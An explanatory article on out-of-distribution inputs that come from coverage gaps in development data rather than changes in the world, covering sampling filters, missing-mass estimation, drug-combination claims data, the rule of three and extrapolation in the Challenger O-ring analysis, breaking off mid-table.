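# Out-of-distribution inputs in an unchanged world: ranges, combinations and populations missing from development data

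## How an input can be new when the world has not changed

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data used to build and test a system. The term comes from machine learning, but the problem concerns anything that its makers could check on only a limited set of cases, such as a medical device, an aircraft or a statistical model. Discussions of the problem often begin with a change, such as a pandemic altering how people shop or a sensor aging. But an input can also be new to a system when nothing has changed, because it was always possible and the data did not include it.

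Software that outlines organs on CT scans can perform poorly on young children if it was trained only on adults. Radiotherapy planners need the outlines to keep radiation away from healthy tissue. *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024) tested models trained on scans of adults, of children, or of both against outlines drawn by human experts. It measured agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, and runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The models trained only on adults did worst on children aged two and under, with a mean below 0.5 for the bladder and the spleen. With children's scans in the training data, the mean exceeded 0.85 for every organ in every age group.

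It is less certain how many organs were affected. The study reports that the model stayed accurate on larger organs, such as the liver and kidneys, at every age. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of 20 such studies, gives scores from 0.07 to 0.65 across organs for the same adult-only model in the youngest group. That range is hard to reconcile with the study's finding on the liver, but both papers strongly suggest that the model did poorly on the bladder and spleen.

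Little is new to the model except the infant's body. Hospitals were already scanning infants when the adult scans were collected, and an expert would have outlined an infant's spleen by the same rule then as now. Using a different scanner made no significant difference to the results. The researchers needed no new knowledge of anatomy to fix the problem. They added scans of children, which could have been collected from the start.

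### Two distributions and a filter

The deployment distribution, P, gives the probability of each possible input in use. The development distribution, Q, describes the process that supplied the development data, which is all the data used to build, tune and test a system before anyone relies on it. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives a probability above zero (for a continuous quantity such as body weight, a density above zero). If a hospital treats infants but the developers collected data only from adults, infants are in the support of P and outside the support of Q. A coverage gap is a region of inputs that can occur in use but are absent from the development data.

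In a stable regime, the process that produces cases and the relation between inputs and outcomes both stay the same over time. A regime change is a change in either of them.

Covariate shift, which people often confuse with regime change, is a difference between two datasets in how often inputs occur, where the relation of input to outcome is the same in both. This definition does not refer to time. The adult-only scans show covariate shift within a stable regime. Covariate shift can also result from a regime change. In *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018) give the example of a model that predicts height from weight, fitted to the US population of the 1980s, which may no longer work because the population's heights and weights have changed. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) describe a regime change that is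 not covariate shift: buying behaviour before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, when the relation between shoppers' characteristics and their purchases changed.

A simple model shows how Q can come apart from P while the world stands still. Let each case with input x enter the development data with probability π(x). Then

Q(x) = π(x) · P(x) / c

where c is the overall share of cases that enter. If π is the same for every x, it cancels and Q equals P. Otherwise the collection works as a filter. Take an invented hospital where 5% of scans show children, and suppose the developers collect one adult scan in five but one child's scan in fifty. Then c is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.191, and children make up 0.001/0.191, or about half a percent, of the development data. A thousand scans would contain about five children instead of fifty.

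Statisticians can correct for this selection using Bayes' formula. Giving each collected case the weight c/π(x) recovers P, so in the example each child's scan counts ten times as much as an adult's. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) derives this correction under the assumption that every case in the support of P has a non-zero chance of selection, so that the two supports coincide. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) includes the same condition in its definition of a sample. If π(x) = 0, the weight would require dividing by zero. There would also be no scan to apply it to, and collecting more data under the same rule would not produce one.

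The correction becomes less reliable well before π(x) reaches zero. In the example, five scans have to represent fifty, so any oddity in one of them is multiplied by ten. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites Liu and Ziebart's finding that weighting errors can become excessively large when the selection bias is pronounced. In practice, a region with π(x) close to zero is therefore nearly as bad as one with π(x) equal to zero, so the working definition of an out-of-distribution input has to include regions with "almost none" of the development data.

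The filter preserves the relation between input and outcome only if selection depends on x alone. Suppose a blood test has a different normal range in infants and the records omit age. Collecting data only from adults then changes what a given reading means, so the result is not covariate shift in the recorded inputs. Where π(x) = 0, Q has no cases, so the development data contain no relation between input and outcome to compare with the one in P. We can only assume that the familiar relation continues into the gap, and that assumption needs support from another source, such as physics or physiology.

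Researchers can create such a gap by deleting data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, cut connected regions out of the interior of 40 regression datasets, trained models on what remained and tested them on the removed part. They call this diversity shift, meaning that the test data come from an input region unseen in training while the data-generating process stays the same. A model built from smooth curves lost significantly less accuracy in the holes than LightGBM, a widely used model built from decision trees. The researchers searched for the holes that reduced accuracy most, so the losses are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary gap. In their illustration, the outcome follows a product of two cosines. Many small missing patches do little harm because a model can fill them from the surrounding data, but a hole about as wide as the waves removes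 the information needed to fill it. The harm from a gap therefore depends on its size relative to how quickly the outcome varies across it.

### Missed by luck or left out by rule

A region can be empty in the development data for two reasons. Even if Q equals P exactly, a finite sample may lack some rare kind of case. For example, a condition that affects one patient in 10,000 will probably be absent from 1,000 records. Or the collection process may exclude the case, so that Q differs from P although nothing has changed over time.

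Chung and colleagues define the unknown examples as U = T − S, where T is the test set and S is the training set. They point out that U contains examples even without covariate shift. They call these examples "benign" if they are missing from the training set by chance and "malignant" if they are missing because the training and test distributions differ. More training data helps with benign examples but not with malignant ones.

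Taken literally, the set difference works for items that can recur exactly, such as companies that appear in several overlapping databases, the setting these researchers had in mind. No two CT scans are identical, so for images U would be nearly all of T. The difference is not very informative until someone groups the inputs into kinds, and the result depends on the groups they choose. For example, a dataset with many children may still have no premature infants, a gap that would be missed if all children were grouped together.

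The word "benign" may also mislead. Chung and colleagues use it because chance omissions do not pull the training distribution systematically away from the target, and so do little harm to the model's quality on average. In their algebra, the unknown examples contribute to the gap between test error and training error in proportion to their share of the test set and the mean loss on them. If one group of people makes up a thousandth of the test set and the model is wrong about every one of them, they add only a tenth of a percentage point to that gap, which an engineer watching average accuracy would hardly notice.

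An age limit in a study protocol openly sets π(x) to zero, but a study's design can also exclude people without anyone deciding to exclude them. Chung and colleagues also cite the US Census Bureau's difficulty in reaching people who have no smartphone or internet access, or who fear contact with the authorities, and they stress that a group is sometimes completely absent, not just present in small numbers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handwriting datasets, from which people may discard illegible characters even though some characters are more likely than others to be illegible. This looks like sensible cleaning, but it removes the hard inputs from the dataset.

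An engineer often cannot tell from the sample alone which cause left a region empty, because the region looks the same either way. Finding the cause requires knowing who was eligible, which sites took part, in which months the data were collected, and what the cleaning removed.

### The dispute over the word

Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, complain that researchers use the term ambiguously. They warn that this ambiguity may lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data when they have done so only in limited cases. They criticise the standard definition, a difference in distribution, and separate four types of data it might mean: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

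Much of the literature applies the term "out-of-distribution" to whole datasets. Mougan and colleagues call new data out-of-distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, while Tamang and colleagues use the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. On these definitions, it makes no sense to ask whether a single scan is out-of-distribution. They also give odd results for single cases. If a hospital's share of children rises from 5% to 10%, its new data are out-of-distribution even when the training set held thousands of children and no individual scan is unfamiliar. If the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, no input can be out-of-distribution, however much it differs from the training sample.

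Because of that last consequence, some would reserve the term for inputs that the collection excluded. In plain language, an input drawn from the distribution that supplied the training data is in the distribution, so "rare" or "unseen" would describe it better. That is a fair point about language, but the system and its developers have access only to a sample from Q, not to Q itself. If the sample misses a region, they have no data from it to learn from, whatever the cause. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) lean toward this broader use of the term in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*. They tie out-of-distribution data to incomplete data, because a training set is a subset of all real-world possibilities and tends to under-represent rare conditions.

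Researchers who build detectors need to judge each input individually. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes out-of-distribution inputs as those outside the support of the training distribution and elsewhere, more loosely, as those that differ significantly from it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), which presents a benchmark for detectors, defines an out-of-distribution distribution relative to a reference distribution, and the detector must assign each input to one or the other. In its example, the reference distribution is a dataset of animals and the out-of-distribution input is a photograph of a car. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so only an object of an unknown class counts. An infant's spleen would not count, because "spleen" was already one of the labels.

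Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, doubt that anyone can draw a line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, by increasing factors. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, with no step at which the images clearly left the distribution. They note that one could call a set of images out-of-distribution when accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold, but the label would then describe the set rather than any single image, and it would depend on the model. They prefer to drop the question and ask whether the model's answer is wrong. That is probably the better question for judging a detector on labelled test data. It helps less when someone wants to know, before using the model,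 what the data have missed, because nobody can count errors in a region with no labelled cases.

From here on, an out-of-distribution input is a single input from a region where the development data have no cases or almost none, whether by chance or by exclusion. This definition is vague in the way Guérin and colleagues object to, both in the choice of regions and in the word "almost", so anyone who calls an input out-of-distribution has to state which of its features they mean.

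### Sorting the hard examples

An input is new because of a coverage gap, rather than a regime change, if it would have been just as new when the developers collected their data.

The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost after launching on a colder morning than any previous launch. Such a morning would have been just as new to the engineers a year earlier, though the local climate already produced one occasionally. Similarly, if developers gather all their data in July, the dataset contains no frost, but the process that brings frost in January is already operating, because a stable regime includes its seasons. "On the day" therefore refers to the process operating on that day, not to that day's weather.

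A newly approved drug, by contrast, is a regime change, because the process that produces cases has changed, even though the human body responds to the drug as it would have ten years earlier. Before approval, almost nobody outside clinical trials took it, so records of ordinary treatment could not have included its users. A new virus is also a regime change if it really is new. If it had circulated for years before any laboratory tested for it, it is not a regime change, because the patients already existed and were just missing from the records.

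First use in another country is harder to classify. The inputs that reach the tool change abruptly on the day someone installs it there, although neither country has changed. By the test, this is a coverage gap, because the second country's patients were alive on the day of collection and would have been just as new to the tool then. The decision to use the tool there widened P. This classification covers only the novelty of the inputs. If the same symptoms point to different diseases in the two countries, the relation between input and outcome also differs, and the developers should have recorded country as a variable.

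Coverage gaps come in three forms. An input can have a value beyond the range the developers tested. It can combine conditions that appear only separately in the data. Or it can come from a population missing from the data.

An input can be new in more than one of these ways. An infant belongs to a population missing from adult data and has organs smaller than any in it. An older child's organs may each match some adult's in size but have proportions that no adult has, which makes a new combination. Laborie and colleagues summarise studies of software that looks for small growths in the lung, where range and population can overlap. One program, developed on adults, found 95.5% of the growths in adults, with two false alarms per scan, and 53.1% in children. The researchers attributed the difference to size, as the growths averaged 5.4 mm across in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. For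 another program, tested on children at the thinner of two scan settings, excluding growths too small for the software's stated limits raised the share it found from 39% to 68%. Reported figures for adults range from 68% to 100%, so size seems to explain a good part of the shortfall, but perhaps not all of it.

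## Why very large samples still miss cases

Collecting more data fills gaps that arose by chance, but sometimes very slowly. If ten common kinds of case make up nearly all of a system's inputs, a few hundred records will probably include all ten. But if a large share of cases belong to kinds that are each extremely rare, there can still be a noticeable chance that the next case is of a new kind, even after hundreds of millions of records.

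Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all the kinds of case that a sample does not contain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives an example with four possible kinds, a, b, c and d. If three draws produce b, c and b, the missing mass is p(a) + p(d), where p(x) is the probability that a single draw produces x. Another three draws might leave out b and d, so the missing mass depends on the sample as well as on the distribution.

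Its average over all possible samples has a simple formula. Suppose the draws are independent and a certain kind has probability p. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and when they do, it adds p to the missing mass. Summing over all kinds gives the expected missing mass:

E[M] = Σ p(1 − p)^n

A kind of input with probability p adds p(1 − p)^n to the expected missing mass, which is the probability that a new input belongs to a kind absent from a sample of n independent inputs. Common kinds add almost nothing because the sample nearly always contains them, and very rare kinds add little because p is small. The amount added is largest when p is about 1/n, and even then it is only about 0.37/n. An expected missing mass of 10% therefore requires more than n/4 different kinds.

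In a hypothetical clinic, half the patients have one of a few common conditions and the other half are spread evenly over 5,000 rare ones, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 records, the expected missing mass is 45%. After 10,000, it is still 18%, because each rare condition has a 37% chance of being absent. After 100,000, it is practically zero, because no condition is rarer than 1 in 10,000. If there were always even rarer conditions, the missing mass would keep shrinking, but perhaps very slowly.

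### Estimating the missing mass from kinds seen once

Nobody can evaluate the formula directly, because the probabilities are unknown. The share of the sample that belongs to unseen kinds doesn't work as an estimate, because it is always zero. In 1953 I. J. Good published a better estimate, which statisticians also credit to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by the number of draws.

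Suppose ten invented patients take the following sets of drugs, where each letter stands for a different set: A, B, A, C, A, D, B, A, E, B. We can leave out each patient in turn and check whether any of the other nine takes the same set. For the first patient, who takes A, someone else does. For the fourth, who takes C, no one else does, so that set is new relative to the other nine. A set is new in this sense exactly when it occurs once in the whole sample. Here C, D and E each occur once, so the estimated probability that the next patient takes a new set is 3/10. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) uses this leave-one-out view to explain why the estimate works, since each patient in turn stands in for the next, unseen one.

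A kind with probability p occurs exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Summing over kinds and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore one draw behind, and Rajaraman and colleagues cite a proof that this makes it wrong by at most 1/n on average.

A single estimate can be off by more. Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large n the mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for any distribution. Its square root, the typical error, is therefore at most 0.0008 for a million draws. The same formula gives 0.25 for ten draws, so the toy estimate of 0.3 is barely better than a guess.

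### Drug combinations in insurance claims

*A dataset quantifying polypharmacy in the United States* (Quinn and Shah, 2017) reports which prescription drugs people took together, based on US insurance claims from 2007 to 2014 that covered about 4.3 billion patient-months. Quinn and Shah divided each patient's record into 30-day windows and listed the drugs whose prescriptions overlapped each window. Patients who took any drug took a median of two, and 5% took eight or more.

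The database contained 220 million distinct exact combinations, meaning that the patient took those drugs and no others. In about 10% of windows, the patient's set of drugs occurred nowhere else in the database. By the Good-Turing estimate, which equals this share, the next window would have about a 10% chance of containing a set missing from the database, if windows were independent draws.

The claims contained only 864 different drugs, but these can form about 373,000 pairs, 107 million sets of three and 23 billion sets of four. The sets of four alone outnumber the windows. Doctors never prescribe most of these sets, but they prescribe enough different ones that the rare sets together account for many cases.

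The paper's totals are inconsistent. The text gives 150 million patients and 4.3 billion months, while the summary table lists 82 million patients and 3.0 billion months, of which 1.7 billion involved any drug. Only the 1.7 billion fits the other results, in which 10% of months had a set that occurred exactly once and the database held 220 million distinct sets. Ten percent of 4.3 billion would be 430 million sets, and 10% of 3.0 billion would be 300 million, both more than the database held. Ten percent of 1.7 billion is 170 million, which would mean that about three quarters of the distinct sets occurred exactly once.

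Quinn and Shah repeated the count on a random cohort of 100,000 patients to see how database size affected the result. The unique share was 20% in this cohort and still half that in the full database, which had about a thousand times as many patients.

If the share follows a power law in the number of patients, these two points give an exponent of about −0.1. Ten times more patients would then reduce the share from 10% to about 8%. Halving it from 10% to 5% would take about a thousand times more patients, or around 100 billion, which is more than ten times the number of people alive. Two points can't establish a power law, since many other curves pass through them, and the share could fall faster or slower beyond the range that Quinn and Shah measured.

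The sentence comparing the two cohorts may also contain an error. It gives the 10% as a share of drug combinations, while the abstract, the methods and the table all give it as a share of windows. If it were a share of combinations, only 22 million combinations would be unique, and the Good-Turing estimate would be 1.3%. The sentence was probably meant to refer to windows, because the same passage discusses how many patients have unique combinations. But the 20% appears only in that passage, so what it measures can't be checked against the rest of the paper.

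More seriously, windows from one patient are not independent. Suppose 100 patients each take a set that nobody else takes, and each stays on it for ten months. Every set then occurs ten times, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, although nearly every new patient might take a new set. Pananjady and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their example, a sequence usually repeats its last value and occasionally jumps to one chosen at random from very many. The missing mass is at least three quarters, while the estimate is on average no larger than the probability of a jump. They correct for this by leaving out each draw's neighbours along with the draw. For insurance claims, the equivalent would be to leave out one patient at a time and count the sets that no other patient took.

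Repetition probably makes the 10% too low as a forecast for new patients, but the windows also create some sets of drugs that were never taken together. If a patient finishes an antibiotic on the third day of a window and starts a painkiller on the twenty-fifth, Quinn and Shah's method counts the two as taken together. Their published figures do not show which effect is larger.

Studies that count each person once avoid the repetition. Bauer, Glenn and colleagues (2013), in *Drug treatment patterns in bipolar disorder*, asked patients to record their psychiatric drugs daily for about six months. Of the 450 who returned enough data, 353 took the same combination on at least half of the days. These 353 patients took 231 different combinations, and about 53% of them took a combination that nobody else in the group took. The Good-Turing estimate gives the next such patient a slightly better than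 even chance of taking a new combination. This sample is much smaller and more specialised than the insurance claims, so the 53% does not belong on the same curve as the 20% and the 10%.

The missing mass can also be concentrated in one part of the population. Sutherland, Daly and colleagues (2015), in *Co-Prescription Trends in a Large Cohort of Subjects Predict Substantial Drug-Drug Interactions*, analysed a US health survey of 10,537 people. Among those aged 65 or over who took three or more drugs, they found at least 98 different regimens per 100 people, so at least 96 in 100 had a regimen nobody else in the group had. The insurance cohort had a mean age of 37, so the share may be much higher than its overall 10% among older patients on many drugs, who also have the most possible interactions.

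The result also depends on what counts as a kind. When Quinn and Shah grouped the drugs into 79 therapeutic classes, the number of distinct sets fell to 39 million and the unique share to 2%. Grouping reduced the estimated missing mass by a factor of five without adding any records. The lower estimate is useful only if drugs in the same class behave alike for the purpose at hand.

Finally, prescribing changed over the eight years. Quinn and Shah acknowledge this and cite surveys in which the prevalence of polypharmacy, the use of several drugs at once, rose from 8% to 15% between 1999–2000 and 2011–2012. If a set of drugs is unique because one of them reached the market in the last month of the data, the cause is a regime change. The 10% therefore includes some sets that had only just become possible, along with those that always were.

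### Why no estimate works for every distribution

Rajaraman and colleagues guarantee a small absolute error, but for rare events the relative error is often more important. If the true missing mass is one in a million and the estimate is zero, the absolute error is tiny. Yet a system that handles a billion cases a year would meet about a thousand cases of kinds its developers had never seen, rather than none.

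*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator can learn the missing mass to any chosen relative accuracy for every distribution, however much data it receives. The proof uses a distribution in which one kind has probability 1/2 and the rest come in pairs, with combined probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Within each pair, one kind is three times as likely as the other. The result holds even if the statistician knows everything about the distribution except which kind in each pair is more likely.

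Suppose a sample contains every kind from the more common pairs, only one kind from the next pair, and nothing rarer. If that next pair has a combined probability of T, all the rarer pairs together also have probability T. The missing mass is then 1.75T if the unseen kind is the likelier of the two, and 1.25T if it is the less likely. An estimator gives the same answer for the same sample, so it must be wrong in at least one of these cases. More data will settle the question for this pair, but the same problem then arises with a rarer one. Mossel and Ohannessian show that the chance of such an ambiguous sample never falls below a fixed level at a suitable series of sample sizes.

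The theorem shows that some assumption about the rare kinds is unavoidable, but it does not imply that estimates are usually far off. The proof guarantees only a relative error above 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no real effort to improve these numbers. In *On consistent estimation of the missing mass*, Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) gave a simpler proof that such an assumption is unavoidable.

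Good-Turing works when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning here that the probabilities of successively rarer kinds fall slowly, roughly as a power law. The number of kinds seen once then grows without limit as the sample grows, so chance fluctuations become small relative to it. If the probabilities instead halve from one kind to the next, the average number of kinds seen once stays at about 1.4 however large the sample. In any one sample the number may be zero, one or three, and the estimate changes with it.

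Ayed and colleagues describe heavy tails with a number α between 0 and 1, where the j-th most common kind has a probability roughly proportional to j^(−1/α). The relative error of Good-Turing then shrinks roughly as n^(−α/2), and no other estimator converges faster for every power law. About n^α kinds have a probability near 1/n, and each contributes about 1/n to the missing mass, so the total falls as n^(α−1). The drug combinations' exponent of −0.1 would correspond to an α of 0.9, a very heavy tail. About 170 million sets were seen once, so random fluctuation would be a minor concern if the windows were independent. The repeated windows and the uncertain wording are better reasons to doubt the 10%.

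Assumptions other than heavy tails can also work. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the probabilities are known to fall by the same factor from each kind to the next, a statistician can estimate that factor from the common kinds and use it to calculate the missing mass. In either case, part of the assumption concerns kinds that nobody has observed, so the sample cannot fully confirm it. Mossel and Ohannessian also extend their theorem to continuous measurements, showing that no method can estimate the probability that a new measurement will exceed the largest so far to a given relative accuracy for every distribution.

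Even under ideal assumptions, Good-Turing estimates only the chance that the process that supplied the sample will next produce something new. It does not cover cases excluded by design. If developers collect only adult scans for a hospital where 5% of scans show children, every child's scan will be of a new kind. With an estimate of 1% for adults, the chance that the hospital's next scan is of a new kind is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. The insurance claims similarly omit people without private coverage. Quinn and Shah also left out hospital treatment and had no records of drugs bought without a prescription.

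### From unseen cases to failures

A system may handle a new kind of case correctly, so the missing mass is not the same as an error rate. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events*, connect the two for a predictor that combines a general rule with a list of memorised exceptions. Engineers build something like this when they patch a deployed model with the right answers to its known errors. The patched predictor makes no errors on its training data, and on new data it fails on exactly the unseen cases that the general rule gets wrong. Its error rate is therefore the part of the missing mass made up of those cases.

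The Good-Turing estimate can be adapted to a rule that has been patched to correct its training errors. Suppose the rule misjudges 600 of 10,000 training cases, and 400 of those are of kinds that occur only once. Patching reduces the training error to zero, but the estimated error rate on new cases is 400/10,000, or 4%. Feldman and colleagues prove that such an estimate is accurate when the region where the rule fails was fixed in advance. It can be inaccurate when the same sample determined that region, as normally happens in training, unless the rule comes from a sufficiently simple class or depends only weakly on the sample.

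If a system has not failed in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. A system that fails with probability p on each trial gets through all n without failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would therefore fail at least once in at least 95% of such test series. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. With ten trials, the rule gives 30%, while the exact limit is about 26%.

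*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* applied the rule of three to 1,250 patients when planning a study of an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. The researchers expected about 16 such problems, so they also planned comparison groups. The limit is only as reliable as the detection of failures, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm and for how long.

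The rule gives an upper limit on the probability of one event named in advance, such as a liver problem or a particular drug combination. If 1.7 billion windows were independent and a named combination appeared in none of them, its probability would be below about two in a billion. The absent combinations could still have a total probability of 10%, because there may be hundreds of millions of them.

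The limit also applies only to the average risk across the mix of cases that the trials sampled. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a rare condition that makes the drug certain to harm the liver. A trial of 1,250 patients has a 29% chance of including none of them, and so might record no harm. The limit of 2.4 per 1,000 would be correct for patients overall, even though the drug would harm every patient with the condition.

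*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can be applied to subgroups, such as those defined by age or sex. If 50 of the 1,250 patients are over 80 and none of the 50 is harmed, the limit for that group is 3/50, or 6%, 25 times the limit for the whole trial. If the trial included nobody over 80, n is zero for that group and the rule gives no limit.

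## Values beyond the tested range

If a drug study included nobody over 80, predicting the drug's effect on an 85-year-old requires extending a pattern found in younger people. This is extrapolation, which is prediction beyond the highest or lowest value tested. Interpolation is prediction between tested values. Both require an assumption about how the outcome behaves where there are no data, but the assumption can usually be weaker for interpolation because there are data on both sides.

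Suppose a student hangs weights of 0, 1, 2 and 3 kg on an invented spring and measures stretches of 0, 1, 2 and 3 cm. If x is the weight and y the stretch, the rule y = x fits exactly. So does this one:

y = x + 0.01 · x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

The extra term is zero at each of the four weights. Between them it never exceeds 0.01 cm, which is too small for the student's ruler to show. At 6 kg the two rules give 6 cm and 9.6 cm. At 10 kg they give 10 cm and 60.4 cm, and the difference grows without limit as the weight increases. A rule with −0.01 in place of 0.01 fits the data equally well and predicts a stretch of −40.4 cm at 10 kg.

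More measurements between 0 and 3 kg would distinguish these rules only if they were precise enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a millimetre. Most people would choose the straight line anyway, because they know from physics that a spring stretches in proportion to its load. But this holds only up to some load, beyond which the metal deforms permanently, and the four measurements do not show what that load is.

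Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far models' predictions can diverge. The predictions can still differ by most of that range, as statisticians found when they reanalysed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

### The *Challenger* launch

The shuttle had two booster rockets, which crews assembled from segments at the launch site. The segments of each booster met at three "field joints", each of which had a primary rubber O-ring with a secondary one behind it. When the booster ignited, rising pressure widened the gap between the metal parts of the joint, and the ring had to seal the gap within a fraction of a second. If the ring responded too slowly, hot gas could rush past it (blow-by) or burn away some of the rubber (erosion).

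*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the loss to a failed seal in the lowest field joint of the right booster.

Engineers could inspect the booster joints from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because one set of boosters sank. The joint temperatures on those 23 flights ranged from 53 to 81°F (12 to 27°C), and the usual figure for *Challenger* is 31°F, just below freezing. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call the step from 53 to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation". The 31°F figure is itself approximate. The Rogers Commission gives an air temperature of 36°F at launch and estimates 28 ± 5°F at the coldest point of the failed joint, while the opposite side of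 the booster, in the sun, was at about 50°F.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA managers. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol first recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature in its flight experience. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rubber and slow the seal. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, but that the launch would be moving "away from goodness in the current data base".

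Someone then pointed out that an earlier flight at 75°F also had blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on the 53°F flight had been much worse. NASA's managers did not accept the company's reasoning, though one of them said he would not launch against its advice. Thiokol's managers conferred privately for about half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

### The flights without damage

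Seven of the 23 flights had damage to a field-joint O-ring, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The flights at 53°F and 75°F each had two damaged joints and the others had one, so these seven flights alone show no obvious trend. But the 16 flights without damage all took place at 66°F or above. Damage therefore occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 19 warmer ones.

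Leaving out the undamaged flights selects cases by their outcome, which can hide a relation between input and outcome even if every remaining record is correct. The Rogers Commission printed both plots, one of the damaged flights alone and one of all the flights. It found that the managers had compared only the damaged flights, and that a careful analysis of the full history would have revealed the correlation between damage and low temperature.

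It is unclear whether anyone looked at such a plot that night. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, say that the data on damaged flights were important in the discussion. Simonoff (1999), in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*, writes that two Thiokol employees supplied the table of damaged flights later, to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts they faxed to NASA were even less informative. The testimony does confirm the reasoning, since someone used the 75°F flight as a counterexample and a Thiokol manager recalled discussing that they had failed to show a direct correlation.

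The Rogers Commission states that damage occurred on three of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. The 20 must include the flight whose boosters sank, so three of 19 is the better figure. The Commission also concludes that damage is almost certain below 65°F, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from four flights. If the true probability of damage were 47%, all four flights would still have damage about 5% of the time.

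Its table of individual flights gives two further reasons to doubt the trend. The first is that the trend depends on which joints are counted. Each booster also had O-rings in its nozzle, and these were often damaged on warm flights. When they are included, ten of the 19 warmer flights had damage, as did all four of the colder ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, compared with about one time in 250 for the field joints alone. There was good reason to focus on the field joints, because engineers considered their secondary rings less reliable, but somebody looking at all the damage would have seen a much weaker trend.

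The second doubt is whether the leak check, rather than cold, explains the trend. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between its two rings, and from early 1984 they used a higher pressure in the field joints. This pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after the change. But among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, all four cold ones had field-joint damage, compared with only two of the 11 warm ones, so the leak check does not explain the whole trend.

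Textbook versions of the data also differ. Simonoff's list of temperatures includes 69 and 78°F where the Commission's table has 67 and 80°F. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two textbook datasets that disagree about the damage. Fitting the same type of curve to each gives a probability of 0.82 with one and 0.99 with the other that any one O-ring is damaged at 31°F. The author considers the dataset that gives 0.82 correct and suspects that the two count slightly different things. Counts from the Commission's table can easily differ in this way. The 53°F flight has two damaged primary rings in its field joints, but five damaged rings if one includes secondary and nozzle rings.

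### What the fitted curves predict

The usual tool for these data is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to a probability p. It uses the logit of p, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and assumes that it changes in a straight line with temperature. A published fit to whether each flight had any field-joint damage is

logit p = 15.043 − 0.232T

where T is the temperature in °F. At 70°F the logit is −1.20, so p is 23%. At 53°F it is 2.75 and p is 94%. At 31°F it is 7.85, which gives odds of about 2,600 to 1 and a probability above 99.9%.

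The usual 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 48% to almost 100%, so the outcome is less certain than the figure suggests. The interval is wide because a small error in the slope makes a large difference 22 degrees below the coldest flight. It is also valid only if the logit follows a straight line at temperatures where no shuttle had flown.

Draper (1995) tested that assumption by fitting six models to the same flights. Each estimated the probability that the primary O-ring in a single field joint would erode, which is lower than the probability of damage somewhere on the flight. Three used different S-shaped curves (logit, probit and complementary log-log). One added leak-check pressure to the logit model, another added a squared temperature term to it, and the last assumed that temperature had no effect. Draper first weighted the models equally, then reweighted them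 by how well they fitted the data, with a penalty for extra parameters.

| Model | Mean probability of erosion per joint at 31°F | Weight given the data |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 97% | 28% |
| Logit | 90% | 29% |
| Probit | 85% | 30% |
| Logit with leak-check pressure | 88% | 6% |
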